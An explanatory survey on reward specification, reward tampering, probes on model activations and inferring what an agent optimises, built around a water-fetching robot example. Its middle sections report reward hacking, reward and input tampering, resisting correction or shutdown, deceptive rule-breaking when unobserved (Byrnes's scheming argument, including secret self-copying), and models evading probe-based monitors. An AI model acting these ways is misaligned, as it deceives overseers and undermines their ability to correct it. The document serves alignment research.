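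Such mixing arises easily when designers learn a reward from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste or only want to be healthy. A common method asks people to compare two short stretches of behaviour and assumes they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider what each stretch leads to. If both start in the same state and last one step, a person who looks ahead will favour the next state with the higher value, and the method will record that value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if enough of these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant.

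They cite an agent that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from such a reward. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. They also describe a hypothetical AI system whose designers want it to shut down. If it gets some reward for each step towards shutting down, it may have an incentive to stay on and keep taking such steps.

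The two lines of research seem to give opposite advice because they choose rewards differently and for different agents. Singh and colleagues, who found that rewarding the means to a goal improved performance, chose their rewards by running a particular limited learner for its whole lifetime and scoring the result on F. Any reward that led the agent to drink all day would have scored badly. Marklund and colleagues' agent maximises its reward exactly, and nobody checks the reward against that agent's behaviour first.

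Rewarding changes in value is safer than rewarding value. Marklund and colleagues report a result by Knox and others that using the optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The result fits Ng and colleagues' theorem, because the optimal advantage is the average, over the possible next states, of the original reward plus a potential-based bonus with V as the potential. But Knox and others also found that agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

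The corridor also shows that a designer may not notice that a reward is misspecified until the agent improves. With the 0.2 bonus, an agent that succeeds when it plans two steps ahead fails completely when it plans three. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt looked for similar reversals in trained agents. They used deliberately misspecified rewards in four environments, including a traffic simulation, and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their networks. More capable agents often scored higher on the misspecified reward and lower on the true one, and in some cases the true score dropped abruptly. A designer who has fitted a reward to one agent's limits therefore needs to test it again whenever the agent becomes more capable, including through training on that reward.

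## Choosing what a reward function reads

After a designer decides which outcomes to reward, a program must compute the training reward using only the information it can access. For the water robot, that information could be the camera image, the technician's test of the liquid, a variable in the robot's world model, or other activity inside the robot, such as the plan it is considering. In every case, the designer's goal is water on the laboratory bench. "Reward" below means the training reward.

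### Rewarding what the camera shows

A reward function that reads observations needs the least equipment, because the program already receives the camera image. But Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, argues that nobody can tell what such a function encourages by looking at it alone. He imagines an ideal judge who studies each image for as long as necessary and rates how good it is. The judge still can't rate a black image, because many situations could produce it, and can't tell a real disaster from a perfect fake.

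The behavior a reward encourages also depends on what the agent can do. Rewarding blue pixels might make a robot look at blue objects, unless it can show itself a solid blue picture forever. A summary below the essay describes a robot meant to gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding blue in the camera image might work if the robot can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

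The same is true of the image reward for clear liquid, which is identical in the following three laboratories. If every bottle on shelf B held water, the reward would send the robot to B and it would always bring water. In the original laboratory, the reward also sends the robot to B, but four bottles in ten hold solvent. If someone hung a poster of a bottle next to the robot's starting point, the best policy under this reward would be to stay and look at the poster.

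Turner's argument is about far-sighted agents that find the optimal policy for a reward function computed from one observation or a few recent ones. He no longer endorses the essay, because it treats reward functions as specifying goals, but its point about optimal policies still applies to any agent that plans with the reward function.

Reward functions that read the whole history avoid the problem in principle. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, a designer can write a reward function that gives reward only while the agent's history matches that policy. In one of their grid worlds, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, one step right and then stopping. But a designer who knows the right policy in such detail could simply program it.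 A useful reward function has to recognise success however the agent achieves it, which is harder if the agent can influence its observations.

### Rewards that the agent never sees

If a reward depends on the state of the environment, someone has to measure that state, and testing every bottle may be impossible. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks what an agent can learn if it doesn't receive the reward at every step. For example, someone in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria in Africa usually doesn't see the result.

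Some goals of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose no observation could tell two liquids apart, but one is worth 1 and the other 0. A robot that considers each equally likely to be the valuable one expects 0.5 from either, and no experience can help it choose better. An agent that knew which liquid was valuable would get 1 on every trip, so the robot falls short by 0.5 per trip on average.

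The designer could replace the reward with the robot's expectation of it, which gives every policy the same expected return as before. But this hides the shortfall, because the better-informed agent would now also score only 0.5.

Kosoy's solution is to make the reward depend only on differences that could show up in observations. The reward is a function of the instrumental state, which consists of predictions about what the agent would observe if it acted in various ways. Two situations that give the same predictions are the same instrumental state. Kosoy considers rewards that vary continuously with this state and for which the reward of a mixture of states is the probability-weighted average of their rewards. For every such reward, the agent can run an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began. These rewards also keep their meaning through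 an ontology change, because they aren't defined in terms of any model's variables. The designer still has to translate the goal into this form.

An experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin the metal's shape. The agent should therefore open the shutter only occasionally, to learn which movements work.

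Suppose testing a bottle of water also spoils it. The robot knows that one shelf is 90% water and the other 60%, but not which is which. If we ignore the longer walk to A, a bottle from either shelf has an expected value of 0.75. If the robot tests one bottle from A and finds water, the probability that A is the better shelf rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and a bottle from A is worth 0.78. If it finds solvent, the probability that B is better rises to 0.8, and a bottle from B is worth 0.84. The test finds water 75% of the time, so the average value after the test is 0.795. The test uses up a delivery worth 0.75 and adds 0.045 to each later one, so it takes 17 later deliveries to make up for the loss.

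Kosoy proves a limit on how much reward an agent loses while learning in this way. The proof assumes that the experiments don't take too long on average and that the agent can't make irreversible mistakes, so it doesn't cover a bodyguard robot that might have to block a bullet. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, its instrumental state is the same whether or not the person survived.

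### Tampering with the measurement

An agent may also be able to influence the measurement itself. Everitt and colleagues analyse this with causal influence diagrams, whose arrows show how actions, states and rewards affect one another. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out incentives, but a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists.

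The water robot's designer wants the robot's action to affect the liquid, the liquid to affect the test result, and the test result to affect the reward. But the robot might also dye the test strip blue or edit the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues call the first input tampering and the second reward function tampering.

In one grid world, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that plans to maximise the reward it receives will set both rewards to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

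Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that agents should evaluate possible futures with the reward program they have now. Suppose the water robot could edit its program to return 10 for any bottle. If it plans to maximise the rewards it will receive, it makes the edit. If it evaluates the future with its present program, it expects that after the edit it would go to B, which the present program scores at only 0.6, so it prefers to leave the program alone and get 0.8 from A.

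This remedy can also make an agent resist legitimate corrections. Suppose the technician is about to change the program to reward solvent instead of water. The robot would then go to B, which is worth 0.6 under the present program, so it gains 0.2 per trip by preventing the change. In the grid world, an agent that reasons this way avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that plan as if their current reward program will control all their future actions. Such a robot expects to keep going to A whatever the technician does, so it has no incentive to interfere. In the grid world, this agent passes the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its program from accidental damage.

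Another option is to treat the technician's entries as evidence about the reward the designer intended. The agent's only incentive regarding the entries is then to make them more informative. That is usually desirable, but the agent might pressure the technician for answers. The designer also has to specify how likely each entry is under each possible intention. The agent cannot learn this from data, because it never observes the intention.

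These results assume, among other things, that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also don't prevent input tampering. The current program would still reward a dyed strip, so the robot has a reason to dye it. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the environment state. The robot would then gain nothing by dyeing the strip or falsifying a test record, since its model predicts that neither changes the liquid.

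### Finding a variable in the world model

A reward on a latent variable requires the world model to contain that variable. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. If nobody tests a bottle's contents where the robot can see the result, nothing in its training requires it to distinguish water from solvent. The designer may have to let the robot watch some tests before the reward can depend on that difference.

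Even if the variable exists, it has no label. A common way to find it is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations (the numbers the network computes internally). The designer could record the robot's activations for several hundred tested bottles and train a probe to predict the test results from them.

The test results may fit more than one property, though. If every bottle of water in the sample has a blue cap and every bottle of solvent has a red one, training a probe to detect water produces the same probe as training it to detect blue caps. A standard measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose someone swaps the caps and the probe still scores a random blue-capped bottle above a random red-capped one 95% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.95 for blue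 caps and 0.05 for water.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this problem in probes meant to detect whether a language model's statements are true. If the answer a model is supposed to give is also the true one in every fitting example, the labels can't distinguish a truth probe from a probe for the prescribed answer. On deceptive examples, where the prescribed answer is false, a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to exactly one. Probes fitted on both honest and deceptive examples reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the network's final layer, where probes fitted only on honest ones scored near zero. The paper therefore questions the usual interpretation of probe failures, that the probe has stopped tracking truth, because the probe may never have measured it. One such failure is an earlier report that AUROC fell to an average of 0.376 on unfamiliar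 subjects after training that never used the probe.

Further training can also change how a model represents the same belief. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the robot's reward is the first number minus the walking penalty. Shelf A is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and B is worth 0.6. If retraining reverses the order of the numbers, A is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and B is worth 0.4. The robot should now go to B, although neither the bottles nor its beliefs about them have changed.

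Smaller changes can matter too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of language models that learn to bluff, fitted probes to detect whether a problem's answer could be derived, then applied them unchanged after further training. One probe, for which a positive score meant "derivable", was 99% accurate on the original model. In ten runs that collapsed, it still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But underivable problems now had average scores between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable ones, so the original cutoff of zero classified typical underivable problems as derivable.

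The right ranking may be enough if the designer only needs to choose the better of two answers, but not if the reward has to be weighed against something else. For example, if training changed the robot's readings to 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, A would still rank higher, but the walking penalty would reduce its value to 0.85, and the robot would go to B.

In the comments on his essay, Turner raises a further doubt about rewarding a learned variable. To get an agent to maximise diamonds, the model's variable would have to separate diamonds from everything else so cleanly that the best policy produces diamonds. A more optimistic commenter compares this to making image classifiers resistant to altered pictures, and suggests tracking uncertainty so that the agent aims for clear cases. Progress on classifiers partly supports this view, but a planning agent can search for errors in situations that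 the classifier's tests didn't cover.

### Matching features before learning a reward

Designers often learn a reward from people's choices, but the robot can learn the wrong reward if it lacks the feature that explains those choices. Suppose someone prefers a distant bottle of water to a nearby bottle of solvent, and both liquids are clear. If the robot's only features are the liquid's clarity and the length of the walk, the bottles differ only in the walk, so the robot infers that people like long walks. Adding a feature for water lets the robot consider the right explanation, but this choice fits both explanations. To tell which is right, the robot also needs the person to compare a nearby bottle of water with a distant bottle of solvent.

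Andreea Bobu and colleagues developed ways to teach robots such features before they learn the reward. In a 2021 method, a person guides a robot arm from a position where a feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a safe distance away. The robot learns a function whose value falls along the path, and can then use it to interpret the person's preferences. In a 2023 method, people look at three motions and say which two are most alike. Their answers show which differences matter to them, so they don't have to name any features. Both methods take people's time, and neither can teach a difference that the robot's sensors can't detect, such as the difference between water and solvent for the water robot's camera.

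Recent work on language models also matches a human concept to a machine feature before computing a reward, but it looks for that feature among those the model has already learned. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They had a stronger model with web search check the claims in a smaller model's answers, and trained probes to predict the verdicts from the smaller model's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, the smaller model had to maintain, retract or correct it. The reward combined other probes' ratings of the retraction or correction with ratings of its legibility and relevance.

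The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The model made almost as many claims as before (63.4 per answer versus 63.6), so it hadn't improved just by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search.

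During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't improve its reward by changing its own activations without also changing its text. Prasad and colleagues found that this was enough to prevent evasion in their experiment, but they accept that evasion might appear with more training. They used the same grading method to produce the probes' labels and to measure the final result, although they also checked the grades by hand.

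### Byrnes's case for reading the agent's thoughts

Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on externally visible behaviour or the state of the world. The image reward and the technician's test are behaviorist, but curiosity rewards are not. Prasad and colleagues' reward is also behaviorist by this definition, because it depends on the trained model only through its text.

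Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AI systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm, because a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose the water robot can take a bottle from B and forge a label saying it contains water. The technician checks 95% of trips, and gives 1 for a forged label that passes and −1 for one that a check exposes. A robot that always goes to A gets 0.8 per trip. One that always forges gets 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9. But a robot that can tell when a check is coming, and forges only when it isn't, gets 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81. The checks make constant forgery worse than honesty, but selective forgery still earns slightly more reward than honesty does.

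Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to come to like breaking rules whenever it can get away with it. If it could secretly copy itself onto the internet, the copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost anything the reward measures. He admits the argument isn't conclusive, since training doesn't find every effective strategy. The argument mainly concerns future systems that plan much as people do, and he claims only that they would want to escape, not that they would get the chance.

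One objection is that training should favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" because it is simpler. Byrnes replies that game-playing agents easily learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Another objection is that designers could set traps and penalise any agent that falls for them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escape attempts. The prisoner learns to recognise bad opportunities to escape but still leaves if the guards are gone and the door is open.

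A commenter objects that supervisors don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The forged-label example supports this, because if the robot can't predict the checks, forging gets less reward on average than honesty once the technician checks more than 10% of trips. The commenter also argues that training over short periods doesn't reward plans that take much longer to produce results. Byrnes answers that people make plans longer than anything they have experienced, such as his ten-year-old's thirty-year career plan. Whether that applies to a trained agent depends on how it plans, so the objection is still reasonable for many present systems.

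Byrnes thinks that human social and moral drives avoid the problem because they aren't behaviorist. His essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses hunger for salt to explain how a brain could combine internal and external information. When someone considers eating a salty cracker, a learned part of the brain predicts that the plan will provide salt. The brainstem compares this prediction with the body's salt level and rewards the thought if salt is low. Byrnes suggests that compassion similarly responds to the thought of someone suffering, so it works even when the person is far away and nobody is watching.

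A comparable reward for the water robot would deduct 0.5 whenever the robot's own model represented a label as forged. An unwatched forgery would then yield 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, less than the 0.8 for going to A. This works only if the reading of the robot's model is correct. A commenter argues that Byrnes's own argument applies here too, with the agent learning to follow the rules unless it can fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees, saying that the argument applies to some non-behaviorist rewards, including curiosity. He acknowledges that the essay doesn't explain exactly how the argument fails for people.

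Another commenter proposes making any reward function more cautious by subtracting several standard deviations of uncertainty from its estimate. With five standard deviations, a familiar trip with an estimated reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.02 still scores 0.7, while a strange plan with an estimate of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0. This gives the agent a reason to investigate the strange plan safely before trying it. But the method depends on the estimated uncertainty being high where the reward estimate is wrong, and a successful deception could make it low.

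### Training on the agent's own activations

Optimising an agent against a probe that reads its internal representation can make the probe less reliable, because the agent may change the representation without changing its behaviour. Recent experiments suggest that the risk depends on how training uses the probe.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had a small language model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe scored each reply for toxicity using the model's activations as it wrote. They then trained the model to prefer the reply with the lowest score to the one with the highest. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten. Using a text classifier instead of probes reduced them to 11%, but this method had an advantage because the same classifier also measured the results.

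Toxicity remained easy to detect after probe-based training. Newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten, compared with 0.770 after training with the classifier. This may be partly because the probes scored the replies before training began, so the model never got a better score for altering its activations. The differences are uncertain because Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and tested it on 100 comments.

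They also added the probe's reading of the current activations directly to the training objective while the model learned from toxic text. Training on this text alone raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the probe, it rose to 35%, only three fewer toxic replies in the test.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) goes further by using probes as the only signal for good behaviour. The model writes a reply, and a probe gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score z, which is positive if the activations look harmful. The penalty for each token is

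max(0, 1 + z)

so a score of 2 costs 3, a score of −0.4 costs 0.6, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. The training program works out how the penalty depends on the activations and adjusts the model to reduce it. Another term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original.

With a fixed probe, the model's activations soon moved to the harmless side of the boundary, but the model continued to give harmful answers. Updating the probe after each change to the model substantially reduced harmful answers while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Each update reused the designer's labelled texts with fresh activations from the current model, so the probe could follow changes in the representation. A similar procedure with probes for deception made another model more honest under pressure. In both cases, newly fitted probes still detected the property after training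 about as well as before.

However, the models trained against harmfulness rarely refused dangerous requests. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe's labels only distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so this reward gives the model no reason to prefer refusing a request over misunderstanding it.

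## Working out what an agent is optimising, and scoring it

An evaluator who did not train an agent often has to infer its learned objective from its behaviour alone. Suppose the water robot goes to shelf B on every trip. It may seek the image of clear liquid, which it can get at B without the longer walk. It may seek water but believe that fewer than 70% of the bottles on shelf A contain it, which makes A worth less than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Or it may seek water and know the proportion on each shelf, but place a larger penalty on walking to A than the designer assumed. If that penalty is more than 0.3, A is worth less than 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

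The evaluator can't tell these robots apart by watching more trips to B, but can do so by changing the situation. Suppose the mistaken robot believes that 40% of A's bottles hold water, and the walk lowers A's value to the reluctant robot by 0.4. The evaluator could let the robot watch a technician test many bottles from A. The mistaken robot would then value A at 0.8 and switch. Alternatively, the evaluator could move A to half the distance. The reluctant robot would then value A at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and switch, while a robot that seeks the image would still get 1 from B and only 0.95 from A.

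| Why the robot goes to B | After it watches tests of A's bottles | After the walk to A is halved |
|---|---|---|
| It seeks the image of clear liquid | stays with B | stays with B |
| It seeks water but believes A is 40% water | switches to A | stays with B |
| It seeks water but the walk costs it 0.4 | stays with B | switches to A |

The tests distinguish the mistaken robot from the others, and the shorter walk distinguishes the reluctant robot from the one that seeks the image. Neither experiment is foolproof. A robot that can't connect the test results with the shelf will stay with B whatever it seeks, so the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it wants the image.

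### Any behaviour fits any reward

Both experiments also assume that the robot chooses actions that serve its objective. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. They wrote about inferring what people want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy π:

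p(R) = π

The planner p includes the agent's biases, false beliefs and lapses. An observer who knows the policy π has to infer both p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with π, because a planner can ignore the reward and return π regardless.

A less trivial answer reverses both parts. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel:

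−p(−R) = p(R) = π

For example, a robot that goes to shelf A may value water and choose the better shelf, because A is worth 0.8 to it and the other shelf 0.6. Or it may have the opposite reward function and always choose the option it values least. A is then worth −0.8 to it and the other shelf −0.6, so it still goes to A.

Further experiments don't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. If the robot switches to A after watching the tests, a robot with the same beliefs but the opposite reward and a perverse planner would have switched too. Other ambiguities are milder. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the observer can't infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour, but this rarely matters. If the observer knows that the agent is rational but has seen it in too few environments, seeing it in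 more will narrow down the reward.

The ambiguity is dangerous for an assistant acting on someone's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some possible reward function makes it fall short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose it has two options, and the person's reward is 1 for one and −1 for the other. The wrong choice falls short by 2. An assistant that doesn't know which is which can do no better than flip a coin, which falls short by 1 on average.

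### Simplicity and the planner

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Suppose a sensible planner and reward for some agent take 10,000 bits. Running the planner on the reward gives the agent's policy, so a program for the policy needs at most slightly more than 10,000 bits.

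Given the agent's policy π, a few more instructions are enough to produce some very strange accounts of what it is optimising. One gives the agent no preferences and a planner that always returns π. Another gives it a reward of 1 for whatever it does, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Neither can be much longer than the sensible account, and either may be shorter. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible account adds only two minus signs to its length.

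A few bits could still matter, because in the standard formal version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the sensible account is about a thousand times as probable as its reverse. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and the perverse planner could be the shorter one in a language whose basic search instruction finds the lowest value. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

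They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the strange ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible account has to specify how strong this bias is in each case and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify what counts as rational, though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

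The conjecture is less convincing for some machines. The shortest program for a chess engine's moves probably contains the engine's search procedure and its scoring of positions. An account that gives the engine no preferences would then just put the same scoring inside the planner, and would be hardly any shorter.

If behaviour and simplicity are not enough, the observer can look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a full house and decides to call. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above 0.5. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chance from his confident play and calls because it is below 0.5. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but an observer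 who knew her procedure could tell which one she has.

This works only if the observer knows which variable in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning. Inferring an agent's objective therefore depends on understanding its internal representation, even if the designer never mentioned that representation in the goal. If the agent has separate parts, an engineer could also replace its planner with one known to work well. A robot that values water would still go to A, while a robot with the opposite reward would now go to B, where the loss is smaller. But a trained neural network may not contain a planner that an engineer could remove.

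### Estimating beliefs before goals

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. A common one is noisy rationality, under which the agent takes better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects from action a in state s, and the sum runs over all its possible actions. A robot that seeks water and knows the stock expects 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B, so by this formula it goes to B on 45.0% of trips. A robot that seeks the image expects 0.9 from A and 1.0 from B, so it goes to B on 52.5%. If the evaluator sees 20 trips in a row to B, that record is about 22 times as probable under the image explanation as under the water explanation.

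An evaluator who assumes the robot's beliefs are accurate would therefore conclude that it seeks the image. But a robot that seeks water and believes that A is 40% water goes to B on 57.4% of trips, and the record is about six times as probable under this explanation as under the image explanation. The evaluator has inferred the wrong goal with some confidence because they didn't consider that the robot's beliefs could be mistaken.

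Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method that allows for such mistakes. They keep the formula for π but calculate Q from the agent's own beliefs T about what its actions do:

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T

V(s′) is the value of the next state under the same beliefs. The observer first watches someone perform tasks with known rewards, and finds the T that makes the person's actions most probable. The observer then keeps that T and infers the reward in new tasks.

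A single known task isn't enough to infer T, because the observer could explain any action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out, since the same T has to explain the person's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting T to outcomes that some action could really produce.

They tested the method in a simulated grid world, on artificial users with badly wrong beliefs. The usual method, which assumes accurate beliefs, failed to learn the users' rewards, while the two-stage method learned them accurately. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Armstrong and Mindermann's result helps explain this, because when an observer knows neither the beliefs nor the rewards, an error in its estimate of one can offset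 an error in its estimate of the other.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their play would have made more sense in a slower game. To help them, the program used this finding to work out where each player expected a command to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

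The improvement shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it doesn't show that the players held them. As Reddy and colleagues point out, people might know the real physics and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding. The test of inferring unknown rewards used only simulated users.

The evaluator could try the same approach on the water robot by telling it to fetch solvent. If the robot believes that A is 60% solvent, it values A at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B at 0.4, so it goes to A. If it knows the stock, it values A at 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and goes to B. But this calibration works only if the robot adopts the goal it is given. People in an experiment usually cooperate, whereas a trained agent's learned objective may match neither the instruction nor its training reward.

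Newer work also treats goals and beliefs as a joint problem. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an observer who lists every combination of a goal g and an initial state of the world, gives each a weight w, and updates the weights after each action:

w ← w × P(a | s, g)

Suppose the observer knows neither which shelf has more water nor whether the robot wants water or solvent, and considers the four combinations equally likely. The robot knows the stock and, ignoring the walk, picks the right shelf 90% of the time. After seeing it go to B once, the observer assigns a 45% probability to the robot wanting water and B having more of it, and 45% to the robot wanting solvent and A having more water. The other two combinations fall to 5% each. The observer has learned which goal probably goes with which stock, but still gives each goal a probability of 50%.

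This version of the model cannot represent the mistaken robot's false belief, because it assumes that the agent knows the true state. In their study of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues chose the beliefs of the models they tested, so they did not have to estimate those beliefs.

### Does the answer depend on a frame?

All these methods assume that the evaluator knows where the agent ends and that the agent has an objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can settle such matters without a reference frame, which is a set of prior commitments. It starts from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), which requires an agent to have a boundary, originate its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of them. The paper argues that each requirement depends on a choice by the observer.

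The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a program that learns with a neural network could enclose all the network's layers or only the last few. Quantities such as the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

Whether an action originates within the agent depends on the variables in the observer's causal model. A bird's wingbeat seems to originate within the bird, whereas a wall's collapse under a wrecking ball does not originate within the wall. Formal methods can classify such cases, but a different plausible choice of variables may reverse the result.

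Goals are the hardest requirement to pin down, because any system can be described as pursuing something. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output could be described as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The observer needs another principle to identify the meaningful goals. Whether a system adapts also depends on the standard used. A robot that goes to A on a green light and to B on a red one changes its behaviour in response to its input, but it always follows the same rule, so by another standard it doesn't adapt.

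Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on the frame, since it requires all four properties. They call this a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. Their premises support the claim that every verdict needs a frame better than the claim that verdicts differ widely between frames. For the source of action, for instance, the paper claims only that two plausible choices lead to different verdicts in some cases. Some systems might count as agents in every frame anyone would seriously use.

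Although attributions depend on a frame, they are not all arbitrary. Suppose the reluctant robot has a stiff knee. An evaluator who draws the agent's boundary around the whole body might call the robot averse to walking. One who draws it around only the controller, as Sutton and Barto would, treats the knee as part of an environment in which walking carries a penalty of 0.4. Both descriptions predict that the robot will switch to A when the walk is halved, so the evaluators disagree only about how to describe the robot. The claim that the robot seeks the image predicts no switch wherever the boundary is drawn, so an experiment can refute it.

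Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive power as a possible criterion, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Attributing to a working thermostat the goal of keeping the room at 20°C predicts that it will turn on the heating after someone opens a window. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat predicts nothing beyond its fixed output. This criterion rules out many attributed goals that add no predictive power, but it doesn't rule out the reversed pairs of reward and planner, which predict the same behaviour. An evaluator should fix the frame before the experiment, because otherwise they could defend almost any claim about the agent by changing the boundary or the standard of adaptation.

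### What a score is evidence of

Scoring an agent seems easier than working out what it is optimising, because an evaluator can apply the designer's measure to outcomes without knowing the learned objective. But people also use scores as evidence of what an agent can do, and they can misjudge this if the agent is pursuing something else or lacks information the evaluator assumes it has. Amir and colleagues note that experimental subjects may not represent a task as the experimenter does, or share the preferences that the task's reward implies.

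Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system is capable of, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, arguing that they should account for the different constraints on each. The forgetful version of the water robot preferred B because it no longer had a record of which shelf its bottle came from. With the same planner and reward, it would prefer A if it could carry a slip of paper naming the shelf.

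In September 2026, a similar difference in memory changed a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that connects the model to the game and manages how much of the earlier turns is available to it. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

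The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, the model scored 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter, so the harness still made a difference of about 36 points. Across all settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with Standard and from 96.7% to 99.9% with Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lowest Provider Adapter score, with reasoning set to "none", was 34 points above the best Standard score.

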